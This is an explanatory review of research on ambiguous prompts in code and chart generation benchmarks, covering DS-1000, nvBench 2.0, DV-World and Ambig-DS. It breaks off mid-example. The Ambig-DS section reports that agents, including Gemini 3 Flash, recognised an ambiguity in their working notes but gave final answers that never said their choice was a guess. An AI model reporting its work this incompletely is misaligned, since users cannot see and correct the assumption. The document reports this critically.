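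The original wording may have misled the models, but any change to a prompt can alter a model's output, and some changes will fix a wrong program by chance. The study's main evidence against chance is that some problems improved in more than one model. After the wording was made vaguer, 69 of the 1,055 problems improved in at least two of the ten models, compared with about 58 expected if each model's improvements were spread randomly across problems. When requirements were removed, 27 problems improved in at least two models, compared with about 31 expected by chance. The agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that the original wording was misleading. The paper presents its explanations as hypotheses to test, and they are no reason to leave requirements out of a request.

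### What students leave out

All of these experiments start with a complete description and damage it, but real users often leave out information to begin with. In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had taken one programming course. The students saw a function heading and some tests, then described the function for a model to write.

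In one task, `total_bill` adds up a grocery list and applies sales tax. A student's first description covered the multiplication, the sum and the tax, but the generated code failed. For one test, the calculation gives 15.4401 instead of the expected 15.44. The student added a sentence about rounding to two decimal places, and the new code passed. Most students who attempted this task succeeded on their second try after adding the same detail, which can't be inferred from the name `total_bill` even though the name indicates much of what the function does.

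Lucchetti and colleagues tested the effect of wording separately from content by swapping technical terms for other words that students used, in 65 different substitutions. Most had little effect, and replacing an unconventional term with the standard one never reliably helped. Some of the harmful substitutions changed the meaning, such as "set" (a different data type in Python) for "list", or "print" for "return".

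Missing information mattered much more. Experts listed the details, or "clues", that each task needed. Students' final prompts succeeded 90% of the time if they contained every clue and 29% of the time if even one was missing. When the team reran the final prompts on a GPT-4o model, the pass rates were 86% and 46%. The experts based their lists partly on what successful prompts contained, which exaggerates the difference somewhat, but the students' revisions support the same conclusion. Students who got stuck returning to the same wrong output mostly reworded their prompts, while most of those who got unstuck had added a clue or more detail.

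In the LeetCode experiment, models could handle the loss of most of the description, probably because a famous problem has one well-known version that a model can use to fill in what is missing. The students' tasks, by contrast, had details, like the rounding, that a model could not recover this way.

Occasionally the model wrote incorrect code even when the description was complete. One student asked for the total mass of the planets in a dictionary, a Python table of names and values. The function heading named the dictionary `planets`, and the model turned "if the key is a planet" into `if key in planets`. That condition is true of every entry, so the program added up everything in the dictionary.

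## Plotting instructions that leave out colours, sizes and functions

Like the students' prompts, requests for charts often lack details from the start. İnan and colleagues judged 57% of the 155 plotting instructions in one benchmark to be ambiguous, even though its makers had tried to remove the ambiguity.

### Text in place of a picture

Lai, Li and colleagues (2022) turned 451 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow into *DS-1000*, a benchmark of a thousand data-science problems. Many of the questions about Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, included a picture of an example chart. Coding models of the time couldn't read pictures, so the team replaced the pictures with short instructions such as "Plot y over x and show blue dashed grid lines". The plotting instructions average 21 words, compared with 140 for the benchmark as a whole.

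The team tried to make every problem unambiguous but acknowledges that many leave some parameters open, such as a chart's colour scheme. The tests are meant to allow for this. Each one first compares the model's chart with the chart from a reference program. If the images differ, it checks a few relevant properties, such as whether there are grid lines and what colour they are. Many problems plot new random numbers on every run, so their images almost never match and the property check decides the result.

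Lai and colleagues also reviewed a sample of graded programs by hand and found that only 0.5% of the rejected ones were correct. This suggests that few rejections were due to bugs in the tests, but it is weak evidence about ambiguity. The reviewers were the benchmark's own annotators, who knew the intended reading and would probably have marked a different reasonable reading as wrong.

*DSCodeBench* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, also describes DS-1000's problem statements as ambiguous. More recent benchmarks have similar gaps. *TestJack* (2026) counts a requirement as ambiguous if the prompt doesn't state it and most models with passing attempts skip it. By that rule, 29 of the 113 software tasks in DeepSWE (25.7%) have underspecified prompts, even though they were written from scratch and reviewed. The rule is based on what models do, whereas İnan's team judged the wording, so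 the two percentages aren't comparable.

### Three kinds of ambiguity

İnan and colleagues sorted the ambiguous instructions into three overlapping categories. They put 73.8% under underspecification, 23.8% under semantic ambiguity and 11.9% under presupposition.

An instruction is semantically ambiguous if a word or phrase in it has several meanings. Examples are "color plot", "grouped histogram" and "regular matplotlib style plot". Another ambiguous instruction is "draw a full line from (0,0) to (1,2)". The reference program uses Matplotlib's `axline` function, which extends the line past both points to the edges of the chart. Many people would only connect the two points, perhaps taking "full" to mean solid instead of dashed, and their program would fail. The next problem in the benchmark is to draw a "line segment" between the same points, which makes the intended contrast clear, but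 a model receives only one problem at a time.

Presupposition means that the instruction relies on a default setting. For example, one instruction is to keep a plot blue, and the reference program doesn't set a colour because the library already uses blue. This causes trouble if the user expects one default and the model writes code for another. Defaults can also change when a library is updated. Lai's team used a fixed version of every library because the same code can behave differently in another version.

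An instruction is underspecified when the intended chart departs from the defaults in a way that the instruction doesn't mention or only partly describes. For example, one instruction is to leave "enough" space between subplots, but it gives no amount. Another is to use plus-shaped markers with a thickness of 7, but the reference program also sets their size to 20.

The boundaries between the categories are unclear. İnan and colleagues list "full line" as an example of underspecification, but elsewhere they label the whole instruction as semantic ambiguity. They did the labelling themselves, and on a sample of 25 instructions their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.587. If they were only deciding whether each instruction was ambiguous, and each answered yes 57% of the time, this kappa would mean they agreed on about 20 of the 25. People who hadn't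 invented the categories might agree less. The 57% is therefore a rough estimate, though it would have to be very wrong for the benchmark to count as unambiguous.

### Omissions that the tests ignore

An omitted detail affects the pass rate only if the test checks it. The problems, reference programs and tests are available on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, and the tests don't check many of the omitted details. The test for the plus-shaped markers checks their thickness but accepts any size. In another problem, the reference program gives the legend the title "xxx", which the instruction doesn't mention and the test doesn't require.

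Other omissions often lead to failed tests. One instruction is to draw a seaborn "relation plot" of a table with height, weight and gender, coloured by gender (seaborn is a plotting library built on Matplotlib). It doesn't specify the axes, but the test requires weight on the horizontal axis and height on the vertical one. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the main model in İnan's experiments, passed in only 2 of 30 attempts. The choice of function can matter too. For a "color plot" of a grid of numbers, the test accepts a chart made with `imshow` but rejects a very similar one made with `pcolor`.

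With the original instructions, GPT-4o passed 68.38% of the problems, or 106 of 155. Even if all 49 failures came from ambiguous instructions, the model would still have passed about 39 of the roughly 88 problems that İnan's team considered ambiguous. For each of these, it either guessed what the benchmark's authors wanted or made a different choice that the test didn't check, such as a marker size that a real user might have disliked.

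### Ambiguity as avoidable error

İnan and colleagues define ambiguity as the part of a model's error that better wording would have removed:

ambiguity = E(I, C(U)) − E(I, C(U*))

The chart the user has in mind is I, and the instruction is U. C(U) is the range of programs the model might write in response, each with some probability. E measures how far those programs fall short of I, for example as the share that fail the tests. U* is the wording, from a set of "reasonable" instructions, that minimises this error. If a model fails a third of the time with the original wording and never with the best wording, the ambiguity is about 0.33. Any error that remains with the best wording comes from the model's limitations.

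The definition separates unclear communication from lack of skill. It also makes ambiguity depend on the model and the user. Suppose a model always interprets "sales" as revenue. Under the formula, the request "plot sales by region" is then unambiguous on that point for a user who wants revenue, but very ambiguous for one who wants units.

How the formula attributes failures depends heavily on which instructions count as reasonable. İnan and colleagues mention the option of counting every grammatical English sentence of finite length. That would include sentences that dictate the entire program in words, so the formula would attribute to the user's wording some failures that most people would attribute to the model's lack of skill.

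The formula can also count a faulty test as ambiguity. One DS-1000 instruction is to rotate the axis labels clockwise by 45 degrees. The reference program sets the rotation to 45, but Matplotlib measures angles counterclockwise, so the labels turn the wrong way. A program that correctly follows the instruction therefore fails the test. If someone rewrote the instruction to say "set the rotation to 45", the model would pass, and the formula would count the improvement as a reduction in ambiguity.

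Nobody can search every possible wording for U*, so İnan and colleagues gave GPT-4o the reference program, the reference picture or the tests and had it rewrite each instruction. Rewrites based on the program raised the pass rate from 68.38% to 87.74%, those based on the tests raised it to 81.29%, and those based on the picture left it unchanged. The estimated average ambiguity is therefore 19, 13 or 0 percentage points, depending on what GPT-4o was given. The highest figure probably includes some leakage, since a rewrite based on the program can name the function to use.

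### Trying to detect ambiguity automatically

In practice, an assistant would need to recognise an ambiguous instruction without seeing the answer. İnan and colleagues compared several automatic scores with their own labels. In repeated parameter counting, the model writes several programs and the method counts the function calls and settings that stay the same, on the theory that the fewer there are, the more ambiguous the instruction is. The optimal result gap applies the formula using the rewritten instructions, so it requires the answer. In self-verification, the model reports how uncertain it is about its solution. In the last method, the model rates the instruction's ambiguity from 1 to 10, with or without a description of the three categories.

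The table gives each score's AUC, the chance that an instruction in the category scores higher than one outside it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect scores would give 1.

| Score | Semantic ambiguity | Underspecification | Presupposition | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, with categories | 0.585 | 0.530 | 0.622 | 0.579 |
| Rating, without categories | 0.655 | 0.453 | 0.447 | 0.518 |
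| Result gap, from tests | 0.561 | 0.494 | 0.445 | 0.500 |
| Result gap, from picture | 0.597 | 0.450 | 0.451 | 0.499 |
| Result gap, from program | 0.527 | 0.495 | 0.326 | 0.449 |
| Repeated parameters | 0.450 | 0.412 | 0.466 | 0.443 |
| Self-verification | 0.380 | 0.399 | 0.493 | 0.424 |

The best average AUC is only 0.579, where 0.5 is chance, and the best score for underspecification, by far the most common category, is 0.530. An assistant that used any of these scores to decide when to ask a question would ask almost at random. The paper concludes that its measures predict the ambiguity categories and do better than a model's stated uncertainty. The best measure does beat stated uncertainty, but that means little here, because self-verification averages below 0.5 and reversing it would raise its average to 0.576, almost level with the best measure. Only about ten instructions involve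 presupposition, so chance alone could easily move the scores for that category by 0.1.

The result gap did poorly even though it comes directly from the team's definition. One likely reason is that the human labels cover every omission, including those that don't affect the test result, such as the marker size, while the gap registers only those that do. Measures that compare several programs have a further weakness, because a model may settle on one reading and repeat it every time. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) calls this risk "semantic collapse".

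### Conversations with a simulated user

İnan and colleagues then tested whether a conversation could supply the missing details. One copy of GPT-4o played the user and could see either the reference program or the picture it produces. Another played the coder, which first wrote several draft programs from the original instruction and then discussed them with the simulated user for a set number of turns, without writing new code. It then wrote a final program based on the conversation.

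The coder used one of three styles. In the cooperative style, it tried to work out what the user had in mind and reach a solution quickly. In the discursive style, it linked each remark to the previous one, for example as a correction or a clarifying question. In the inquisitive style, it looked for an unstated question behind the user's instruction and answered it.

The next table gives the pass rates after these conversations. The pass rate was 68.38% with no conversation and 87.74% with instructions rewritten from the reference program. "Gap closed" is the improvement over 68.38% as a share of this 19.36-point difference.

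| Style | User sees program | Gap closed | User sees picture | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 79.44% | 57% | 75.23% | 35% |
| Discursive | 74.11% | 30% | 74.06% | 29% |
| Inquisitive | 66.34% | −11% | 64.56% | −20% |

The cooperative style closed a little over half of the gap when the simulated user could see the program and about a third when it could see only the picture. İnan and colleagues told the simulated user not to reveal the answer, and included the picture condition in case it gave away code anyway. The lower result with pictures may mean that the simulated user leaked some code when it could see the program, but a picture also contains less information, since it doesn't show which function drew the chart.

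The inquisitive style did worse than no conversation. It helped on ambiguous instructions but did enough harm on clear ones to lower the average. In this style, the coder mostly answered a question it had attributed to the user, so the result is not evidence against clarifying questions. For the other two styles, the gains were generally larger on ambiguous instructions, as expected if the conversations supplied missing details. However, the experiment has no control in which the simulated user knows nothing about the intended chart, so some of the gain could come from the extra discussion of the drafts.

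One of the published conversations shows how hard these scores are to interpret. The instruction is "highlight in red the x range 2 to 4", and GPT-4o passed 66.7% of the time without a conversation. In the cooperative version, the coder points out that its drafts differ in transparency, and the simulated user, which can see the reference picture, asks for solid red. The pass rate rises to 96.7%. Agreeing on solid red can't explain the improvement, because the test accepts any transparency and the plotted data are random, so the images can't match anyway. The conversation may have changed which function the model used, since the test accepts a band drawn with `axvspan` but not a similar one drawn with `fill_between`. In the inquisitive version, the two also agree on solid red, but the pass rate falls to 16.7%.

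The simulated user also had a much easier job than most real users, because it had the finished chart in front of it and could give a definite answer on every detail the coder raised. A real user may have only a vague picture in mind, may not know what the options are called, and may have no preference about how transparent the red is. İnan and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users may not behave like people. The gains are best read as an estimate of how much a conversation can help when users know exactly what they want.

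The ranking of the styles may not hold for other models either. With CodeLlama as the coder and GPT-4o still simulating the user, the discursive style scored highest, at 46.7% with the program and 49.3% with the picture. The baseline was 42.2%, but the paper attributes it to a different model, StarCoder2, so the size of the gain is unclear.

GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and is well behind the models of late 2026, which would probably make fewer coding mistakes and hold more useful conversations. But better models alone may not raise the score on the original instructions very much. Codex-002, the best model in Lai's tests in 2022, passed 57.0% of the plotting problems. GPT-4o passed 68.38%, about 11 points more, whereas rewriting the instructions raised its score by 19 points. Some of the remaining failures are unavoidable because the instruction "draw a line (with random y) for each different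 line style" appears twice in the benchmark, word for word, with different tests. One test expects a line for each dash pattern and the other a line for each marker shape, so no single program can pass both.

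## Chart requests with more than one correct answer

When several charts fit a request, a test that accepts only one will mark reasonable answers wrong. Designers of charting software faced the same difficulty before language models could write code, because their programs also had to turn a vague sentence into one chart.

### Six charts for two cities

*DataTone* (Gao, Dontcheva and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the problem with the request "show revenue for New York City and Washington DC in 2012". "In 2012" could apply to both cities or only to Washington. Gao's team considers the first reading more likely, and most people would probably agree, but the choice can change which city has the higher revenue. Suppose New York earned $30 million in 2011 and $20 million in 2012, Washington earned $25 million in 2012, and the table covers only those two years. Washington leads by $25 million to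 $20 million if "in 2012" applies to both cities, but New York leads by $50 million to $25 million if it applies only to Washington, because New York's figure then includes both years.

Even with the first reading settled, the team lists six suitable charts, which differ in how they arrange the cities and whether they use bars or lines.

| Arrangement of the cities | Bars | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Together, but distinguishable | Stacked bars over time | One line per city |
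| Added together | Bars of combined revenue | One line of combined revenue |
| In separate charts | Two bar charts | Two line charts |

A chart with a line for each city shows which city earned more and when, but a chart with one combined line doesn't. This list of charts is incomplete because the request doesn't specify whether to plot months or quarters.

### Menus and default rules

DataTone, a program built by Gao and colleagues, drew its best guess and put the alternatives in menus next to the chart. It first compared each word and phrase in the request with the table's column names and values, and with a list of common terms such as "average" and "trend". It scored each pair for similarity in meaning and in spelling, kept the higher score and ignored anything below 0.8. It could therefore match "family income" to a column called "median household income", and could handle minor misspellings.

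When several matches remain, DataTone keeps them all. For example, a user looking at Olympic results types "show me medals for hockey and skating by country". The table has two kinds of hockey and three kinds of skating, and "medals" could mean the total or separate counts of gold, silver and bronze. DataTone draws a chart immediately and shows a menu for each of the three words. Separate menus to the left of the chart control its design.

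The program also applied users' corrections to later requests. If a user changed a line chart to stacked bars, the next request about revenue over time produced stacked bars too. This saves repeated work, but a correction can become a new assumption that doesn't suit the next question. The menus at least keep that assumption visible.

Gao's team compared DataTone with IBM's Watson Analytics, which steered people towards suggested question templates. Fourteen of the 16 participants preferred DataTone, and all 16 found the menus easy to use. Participants also said they worried less about phrasing a request correctly when they could fix the result. This is good evidence that people liked the design, but it doesn't show that they would notice every wrong interpretation. A menu also helps only when the program recognises that a request has more than one possible meaning.

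Tableau, a commercial charting program, relies more on default rules. The user selects columns, and the rules determine how to summarize and plot them. By default, Tableau sums a numeric column, draws a line when the user combines a number with a date, and draws bars when the user combines a number with a category. For the two cities, a date column and a revenue column would give a line of summed revenue. Gao and colleagues adapted the rules behind Show Me, Tableau's chart-suggestion feature, to generate and rank DataTone's charts.

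Fixed rules are predictable. The same columns give the same chart every time, so a user can learn the defaults, whereas a language model may choose differently on a second attempt. But rules based on column types don't identify which column the user meant. If a table has both a product name and a product category, both contain text, so the rules treat them alike, and "revenue by product" is still ambiguous.

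### Building requests with several valid charts

*nvBench 2.0* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that accepts more than one answer to a request. It contains 7,878 requests and 24,076 valid charts, an average of about three per request.

Luo and colleagues started with a fully specified chart and deliberately made parts of the specification ambiguous, for example by allowing two columns where the original used one. They then derived the charts that fit the loosened specification and produced a request to match. Because they had introduced the ambiguities themselves, they could trace each chart back to the request through a series of reasoning steps. Writing ambiguous requests first and then searching for every valid chart would be slow, and annotators would probably miss some.

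One of their examples is "Show the gross trend of comedy and action movies by year". The steps are:

1. Choose the columns. "Gross" could mean a film's worldwide or local earnings.
2. Choose the chart type. "Trend" could suggest a line chart or a bar chart.
3. Assign the columns to parts of the chart, such as the year to the horizontal axis and the genre to colour.
4. Transform the data, by keeping only the two genres and grouping the dates into years.
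5. Combine the choices into complete charts.

The first two steps alone give 2 × 2 = 4 charts. Working in steps can show where an interpretation went wrong. If a model uses the wrong earnings column, the error is in the first step, even if everything after it is correct.

The team trained a model called Step-Text2Vis to work this way, using comparisons between better and worse choices at individual steps. It outperformed the models they compared it with, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-7B. This shows that a model can learn to produce sets of alternatives. But its training and test data came from the same benchmark, so some of its lead may come from learning which alternatives that benchmark counts as valid. The comparison models are also old, so the ranking is weak evidence of how Step-Text2Vis would compare with the best models of late 2026.

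The sets of valid charts cover only the ambiguities that the team introduced, but a real user may leave out something else. A set limited to single charts, for example, would exclude DataTone's two separate line charts, even though many people would find them clear.

### One reference chart or a set

The choice of scoring method can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a request has three equally reasonable charts, and the benchmark stores one of them as the reference. Model A always draws one of the three, choosing each equally often. Model B draws the reference chart 60% of the time and otherwise plots the wrong data. If only the reference chart counts as correct, Model A scores about 33% and Model B scores 60%. Accepting any of the three charts raises Model A's score to 100% and leaves Model B's at 60%.

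| Model | Score with one reference | Score with all three |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 100% |
| B | 60% | 60% |

When outputs are scored against a single reference chart, the model that never makes a mistake scores 27 points lower than the one that makes a mistake in two out of five attempts. Scoring against the full set of correct charts reverses the ranking.

The same effect would be large across a benchmark like nvBench 2.0, which averages about three valid charts per request. If only one chart per request counted as correct, a model that always chose at random from the valid charts would score at least 33%. The exact score would depend on how the number of valid charts varied between requests. For example, if half the requests had two valid charts and half had four, the model would score 37.5%, the average of 50% and 25%.

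If a model returns several charts, we can measure its precision (the share of its charts that are valid) and its recall (the share of all valid charts that it returned). Suppose a model answers the film request with three charts, two of which are among the four valid ones. Its precision is 67% and its recall is 50%. A model that returns one valid chart has 100% precision but only 25% recall. Recall is useful for testing whether a model recognises the alternatives, but it is a poor measure of how well the model serves someone who asked for one chart.

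Scoring against a set of valid charts can also be too generous. If three people type the same request but each want a different one of three valid charts, a model that gives them all the same chart gets full marks, even though two of them have to correct it. This scoring is a fair test of competence because it checks whether the model's answer was reasonable. To find out what a particular person wanted, the model has to ask or state its assumption.

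### Fifteen kinds of missing detail

*DV-World* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask clarifying questions. In 50 of its 260 charting tasks, the agent receives an ambiguous request and can question a simulated user. These 50 tasks contain an average of 3.17 ambiguities each, which the team sorted into 15 types.

| What the request leaves open | Share |
|---|---|
| How many items to include in "top" or "best" | 14% |
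| Whether to sum, count or count distinct items | 13% |
| The time span of "recent" or "latest" | 12% |
| Whether to show a total, an average or a rate | 12% |
| The years covered by a label such as "modern" | 9% |
| The threshold for "high", "large" or "popular" | 8% |
| The number to use as a fixed cutoff | 6% |
| How to divide a range of numbers into groups | 6% |
| The level of grouping, such as city or state | 5% |
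| The chart type | 5% |
| The formula for a derived measure | 4% |
| How to clean or interpret the raw data | 4% |
| Which data a business term refers to | 3% |
| Whether to show amounts or percentages | 3% |
| What to emphasise in a crowded chart | 3% |

The shares add up to 107%, so small differences between them don't mean much, but the overall pattern is clear. The last two rows and the chart type, which Meng's team groups as visual choices, account for only 11 of the 107 points. The rest concern which data to include and what to calculate. These choices are harder for a user to check than the unstated colours and marker sizes in the plotting instructions, because a chart of the average looks much like a chart of the total.

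The percentages describe how Meng and colleagues built the benchmark and may not match what people leave out in practice. The team started with clear requests, had a language model insert the ambiguities, and checked that each one could be resolved using the table.

### A simulated user with a hidden answer

Each interactive task has a hidden document that specifies what the user wants and how to answer particular questions. For instance, if the request mentions "recent" sales, the document might define "recent" as the last three quarters. A language model, GPT-5 mini, simulates the user in two stages. It first screens the agent's question and rejects requests for code, exact column names or the finished solution. If it accepts the question, it replies in one to three casual sentences and reveals no more than necessary. It can also object if the agent describes a plan that conflicts with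 the document.

The team checked 150 of these conversations by hand and found the simulated user faithful to the hidden intention in 133 of them (88.67%). That is fairly good, but an agent that asked a sensible question would sometimes get a misleading answer. Agents benefited more from asking when GPT-5.2 or GPT-5 mini played the user, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 gave less clear replies.

In one task, the agent must find "high-elevation" airports and compare the countries that have them. The hidden document defines "high" as at or above the 90th percentile of the airports in the table, and the comparison covers ten countries. An agent that chose a cutoff of 5,000 feet could draw a reasonable chart but would lose points. Having only one correct answer is fairer here than in a test without conversation, because the agent can ask for the definition.

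A second model marks the result against a list of specific criteria for the conversation and the chart's accuracy and appearance. At least one criterion seems to be a mistake. On the airport list, an agent gets a point if its code both displays and saves the chart, but it can't get that point without breaking its instructions, which say that displaying the chart would crash the program and is not allowed.

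### How the agents scored

The final score is roughly the score on these criteria multiplied by a measure of how well the agent's questions went. The table gives results for six of the ten agents as percentages.

| Agent | Conversation | Accuracy | Appearance | All criteria | Question multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 69 | 61 | 27 | 51 | 80 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69 | 61 | 29 | 51 | 74 | 38 |
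| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 61 | 33 | 51 | 69 | 35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66 | 58 | 32 | 50 | 67 | 34 |
| GLM-4.7 | 57 | 54 | 32 | 46 | 62 | 30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48 | 30 | 15 | 22 | 62 | 18 |

Human participants, who could use search engines and AI assistants, scored 79.6%. The agents scored far lower, only partly because they misunderstood the user. All six agents scored lowest on appearance. The models all date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

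The top four agents were almost level on the criteria, at 50–51%. Most of the difference in their final scores comes from the question multiplier, which is:

0.5 + 0.5 × (questions answered − questions refused) ÷ (questions asked + 1)

If an agent asks no questions, its score on the criteria is multiplied by 0.5. The multiplier rises to 0.75 with one answered question and to 0.875 with three. If two agents both earned 80% on the criteria, the one that asked three questions would finish with 70% and the one that asked none with 40%, even if the one that asked none had guessed every detail correctly and stated its assumptions.

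Meng and colleagues say that the multiplier discourages redundant questions, but a fourth or fifth question still raises it as long as the simulated user answers. The criteria partly offset this. In the airport task, one of the 22 points depends on avoiding redundant questions and another on disclosing the defaults used, but the multiplier has much more influence than these two points. The final scores are best read as a measure of how well agents do when they are expected to ask questions. The agents were also instructed to ask whenever anything was unclear.

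Some agents still asked too few questions. Avoiding conversation with the user accounted for 59% of the errors the team classified for GLM-4.7, which tended to simplify the task and proceed on its own assumptions. In 60% of GPT-5.2's classified errors, by contrast, the model had established what the user wanted but failed to produce the right chart.

Gemini 3 Pro also gained the most from asking questions, with a 23% improvement over its performance without them, while weaker models did worse when they could ask. The team's explanation is that badly chosen questions add noise, which seems plausible, since a question about colour uses up a turn without establishing whether "high" means the top tenth of airports.

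### Dates spaced like categories

Agents can only ask about choices they notice, and some of their assumptions are about the format of the data rather than the request. *Plotting via Claude*, a blog post from February 2026, describes a chart in the economist Paul Krugman's newsletter. The chart showed how strongly Kevin Warsh, soon to be nominated as chair of the US Federal Reserve, had favoured tight monetary policy in statements since 2006. Neil Dutta supplied the chart, and had apparently used Anthropic's Claude to score the statements and plot the scores.

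The points were evenly spaced along the horizontal axis, although the dates were not. *Plotting via Claude* suggests that Claude treated entries such as "2006-10" as categories. The post doesn't include the code, so this is an inference from the finished chart, but it fits the result well. In Python, for example, Matplotlib places text labels one step apart in the order they appear. If the program first converts the labels to dates, the spacing matches the time between them.

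Suppose three statements date from October 2006, December 2006 and December 2011. The gaps are 2 months and 60 months, but a chart that treats the dates as categories makes them equally wide, so a change of opinion over five years looks as sudden as one over two months. In the published chart, the even spacing hid a gap of several years after Donald Trump passed Warsh over for the same post in his first term. Krugman told readers that they could find the gap if they looked carefully at the dates. The gap was obvious when the blogger redrew the chart with a time axis.

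Treating dates as categories can be right, as in a bar chart with one total for every month, where even spacing is normal. It is misleading when the dates are irregular and the reader is supposed to judge how something changed over time. The mistake is older than AI-generated charts. Meng's team lists confusion between date and text axes among the common faults people report on spreadsheet forums.

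A reader has little reason to suspect a problem, because the chart has a title, labelled dates and a point for every statement. An automatic check that only compared each plotted score and date label with the table would also miss the error, which is in the distances between the points.

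## Data-science tasks with two possible targets or no stated metric

When an agent builds a predictive model, the result may be only a file of predictions, where a wrong assumption about the task is not visible. A careful reader can spot a badly spaced date axis on a chart, by comparison. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) studied two such assumptions: which column of a table to predict, and which metric, or scoring rule, will apply to the predictions.

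Stoisser's team started with tasks from Kaggle, a website that hosts predictive-modelling competitions. In each task, the agent builds a model from training data that includes the correct answers, then submits predictions for test data that doesn't. The team made an ambiguous copy of each task but kept the original scoring program. In 51 copies, either of two columns could be the target, meaning the column to predict. In 61 copies of other tasks, the target is clear but the metric is missing. Comparing results on the original and ambiguous versions of a task separates the effect of the missing information from the difficulty of the task.

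### Building a false target

The original bike-sharing task is to predict `count`, the number of bikes rented each hour, from the time and the weather. In the ambiguous copy, `count` is called `val_1`, and the table has a second possible target, `val_2`. The instructions only mention predicting a "value", and the weather columns have names like `f_01`.

The team calculated `val_2` from the columns least related to the true target. They combined those columns into one score per row, ranked the rows by score, and assigned the real rental figures in the same order. The example below shows these steps for four invented hours.

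| Hour | Score from weakly related columns | `val_1` (real rentals) | `val_2` (false target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 300 | 40 |
| B | 1.5 | 10 | 300 |
| C | −0.9 | 120 | 10 |
| D | 0.7 | 40 | 120 |

Hour C has the lowest score, so it gets the smallest figure, and hour B gets the largest. The two columns contain the same numbers, so their averages and ranges don't show which is real. A column calculated this way would be suspiciously easy to predict, so the team added random noise to try to make both columns about equally predictable for a standard model. In 29 of the 51 tasks, the two prediction scores were within 0.02 of each other. In seven tasks the gap stayed above 0.1, which may have helped the agent identify the real column.

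In the bike-sharing task, Gemini 3 Flash treated the two possible target columns as casual and registered rentals, and predicted their sum. The original table lists these rental types separately, but the ambiguous copy mentions neither, so they probably came from training data about the competition. A quick check would have counted against this interpretation, because the columns contain the same numbers in a different order, which is very unlikely for two real types of rental. The agent's score fell from 0.937 on the original task to 0.692, but returned to 0.937 when the agent could ask which column to predict.

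### Guessing between two columns

The next table shows each model's average score and how often it predicted the wrong target. A score of 0 means the model did no better than a simple baseline, and 1 means it matched the best known result.

| Model | Wrong target, no question | Wrong target, one question allowed | Score, clear task | Score, ambiguous task | Score, one question allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
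| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 4% | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 2% | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 24% | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 47% | 18% | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 4% | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

The agents predicted the wrong target column in 39–63% of ambiguous runs, which accounts for most of the lost score. Runs that predicted the right column scored an average of 0.70–0.85, depending on the model, while those that predicted the wrong one averaged 0.13–0.17.

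These error rates are weak evidence about the agents' competence, because an agent that guesses at random between two equally plausible columns will be wrong about half the time, however good it is at modelling. The team tried six ways of identifying the true target, including having strong language models reason about the columns. These methods were right in 49–63% of tasks, and none was clearly better than chance. Always choosing `val_1` would have been right in 61% of tasks, because it happened to be the true target in 31 of the 51.

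GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than a fair guess, with about 70% of their valid submissions predicting the wrong target. Invented targets like the bike-sharing sum may partly explain this, because an agent that considers a third option can be wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.85 when it chose the right column, well above its average of 0.61 on the clear tasks, so the correct guesses weren't purely random. Stoisser's team suggests that the true target was easier to identify in some tasks, which are therefore overrepresented among the correct guesses.

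To test whether a question would help, the team let the agent explore the data and write one question of up to 50 words before building a model. A second language model, which had the answer key, replied in a sentence or two and revealed the target only if the agent asked about it. The exchange recovered between 60% and 89% of the lost score, depending on the model.

GPT-5.4 still predicted the wrong target in 24% of these runs, although it asked a question in 94% of ambiguous tasks when allowed to. So it must have asked a question in many of the runs that went wrong, but it may have asked about something other than the target or failed to use the answer.

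Like İnan's simulated user, this answerer was probably more helpful than a real person, since it was always given the target and answered truthfully. But a real conversation could include more than one question. The choice of answerer made little difference in the one case the team checked, where replacing a Claude model with GPT-5.4 changed Claude Haiku 4.5's gain from 0.20 to 0.18.

### What the agents told the user

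An agent that has to guess can at least tell the user that it guessed. According to the paper's introduction, the agents didn't flag the ambiguity in any of the runs. According to an appendix, however, GPT-5.4 presented its choice as open to correction in 4% of its final answers, or about two runs, while the other four models never did.

The appendix also covers the agents' working notes and code. This table gives the percentages for the two-column tasks.

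| Model | Working notes clearly identify the ambiguity | Final answer only names the choice | Final answer invites correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64 | 75 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 56 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 65 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0 | 50 | 0 |

Gemini 3 Flash clearly identified the problem in 64% of its runs but never told the user that its choice was a guess. This is the paper's most important result, because a failure to notice the problem can't explain the omission in those runs.

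"Silent" is a little too strong for some of them, though, because four of the five models named their choice in at least half of their final answers. If an agent reports that it trained a model to predict `val_2`, a user who wanted `val_1` has a chance to catch the mistake. But that report reads like a description of the task, and a busy user may not realise that the agent had to choose.

The lack of questions in these runs is much weaker evidence. In the main condition, the agent wasn't invited to ask questions, and its instructions ended by requiring it to run the code itself and produce the file. An agent that stopped to wait for an answer would have scored zero. However, the agent could have stated its assumption in the final message without affecting its score.

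### Probabilities or yes-or-no answers

The cactus task shows why an agent needs to know the metric even when the target is obvious. The agent has to predict whether each aerial photo contains a cactus. The original instructions name AUC as the metric, which here measures how often a photo with a cactus gets a higher prediction than one without, with ties counting as half. The ambiguous copy refers only to "a standard evaluation procedure". The agent knows that it must fill in a column called `has_cactus`, but not whether to use probabilities or yes-or-no answers.

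Suppose a model makes these predictions for four photos.

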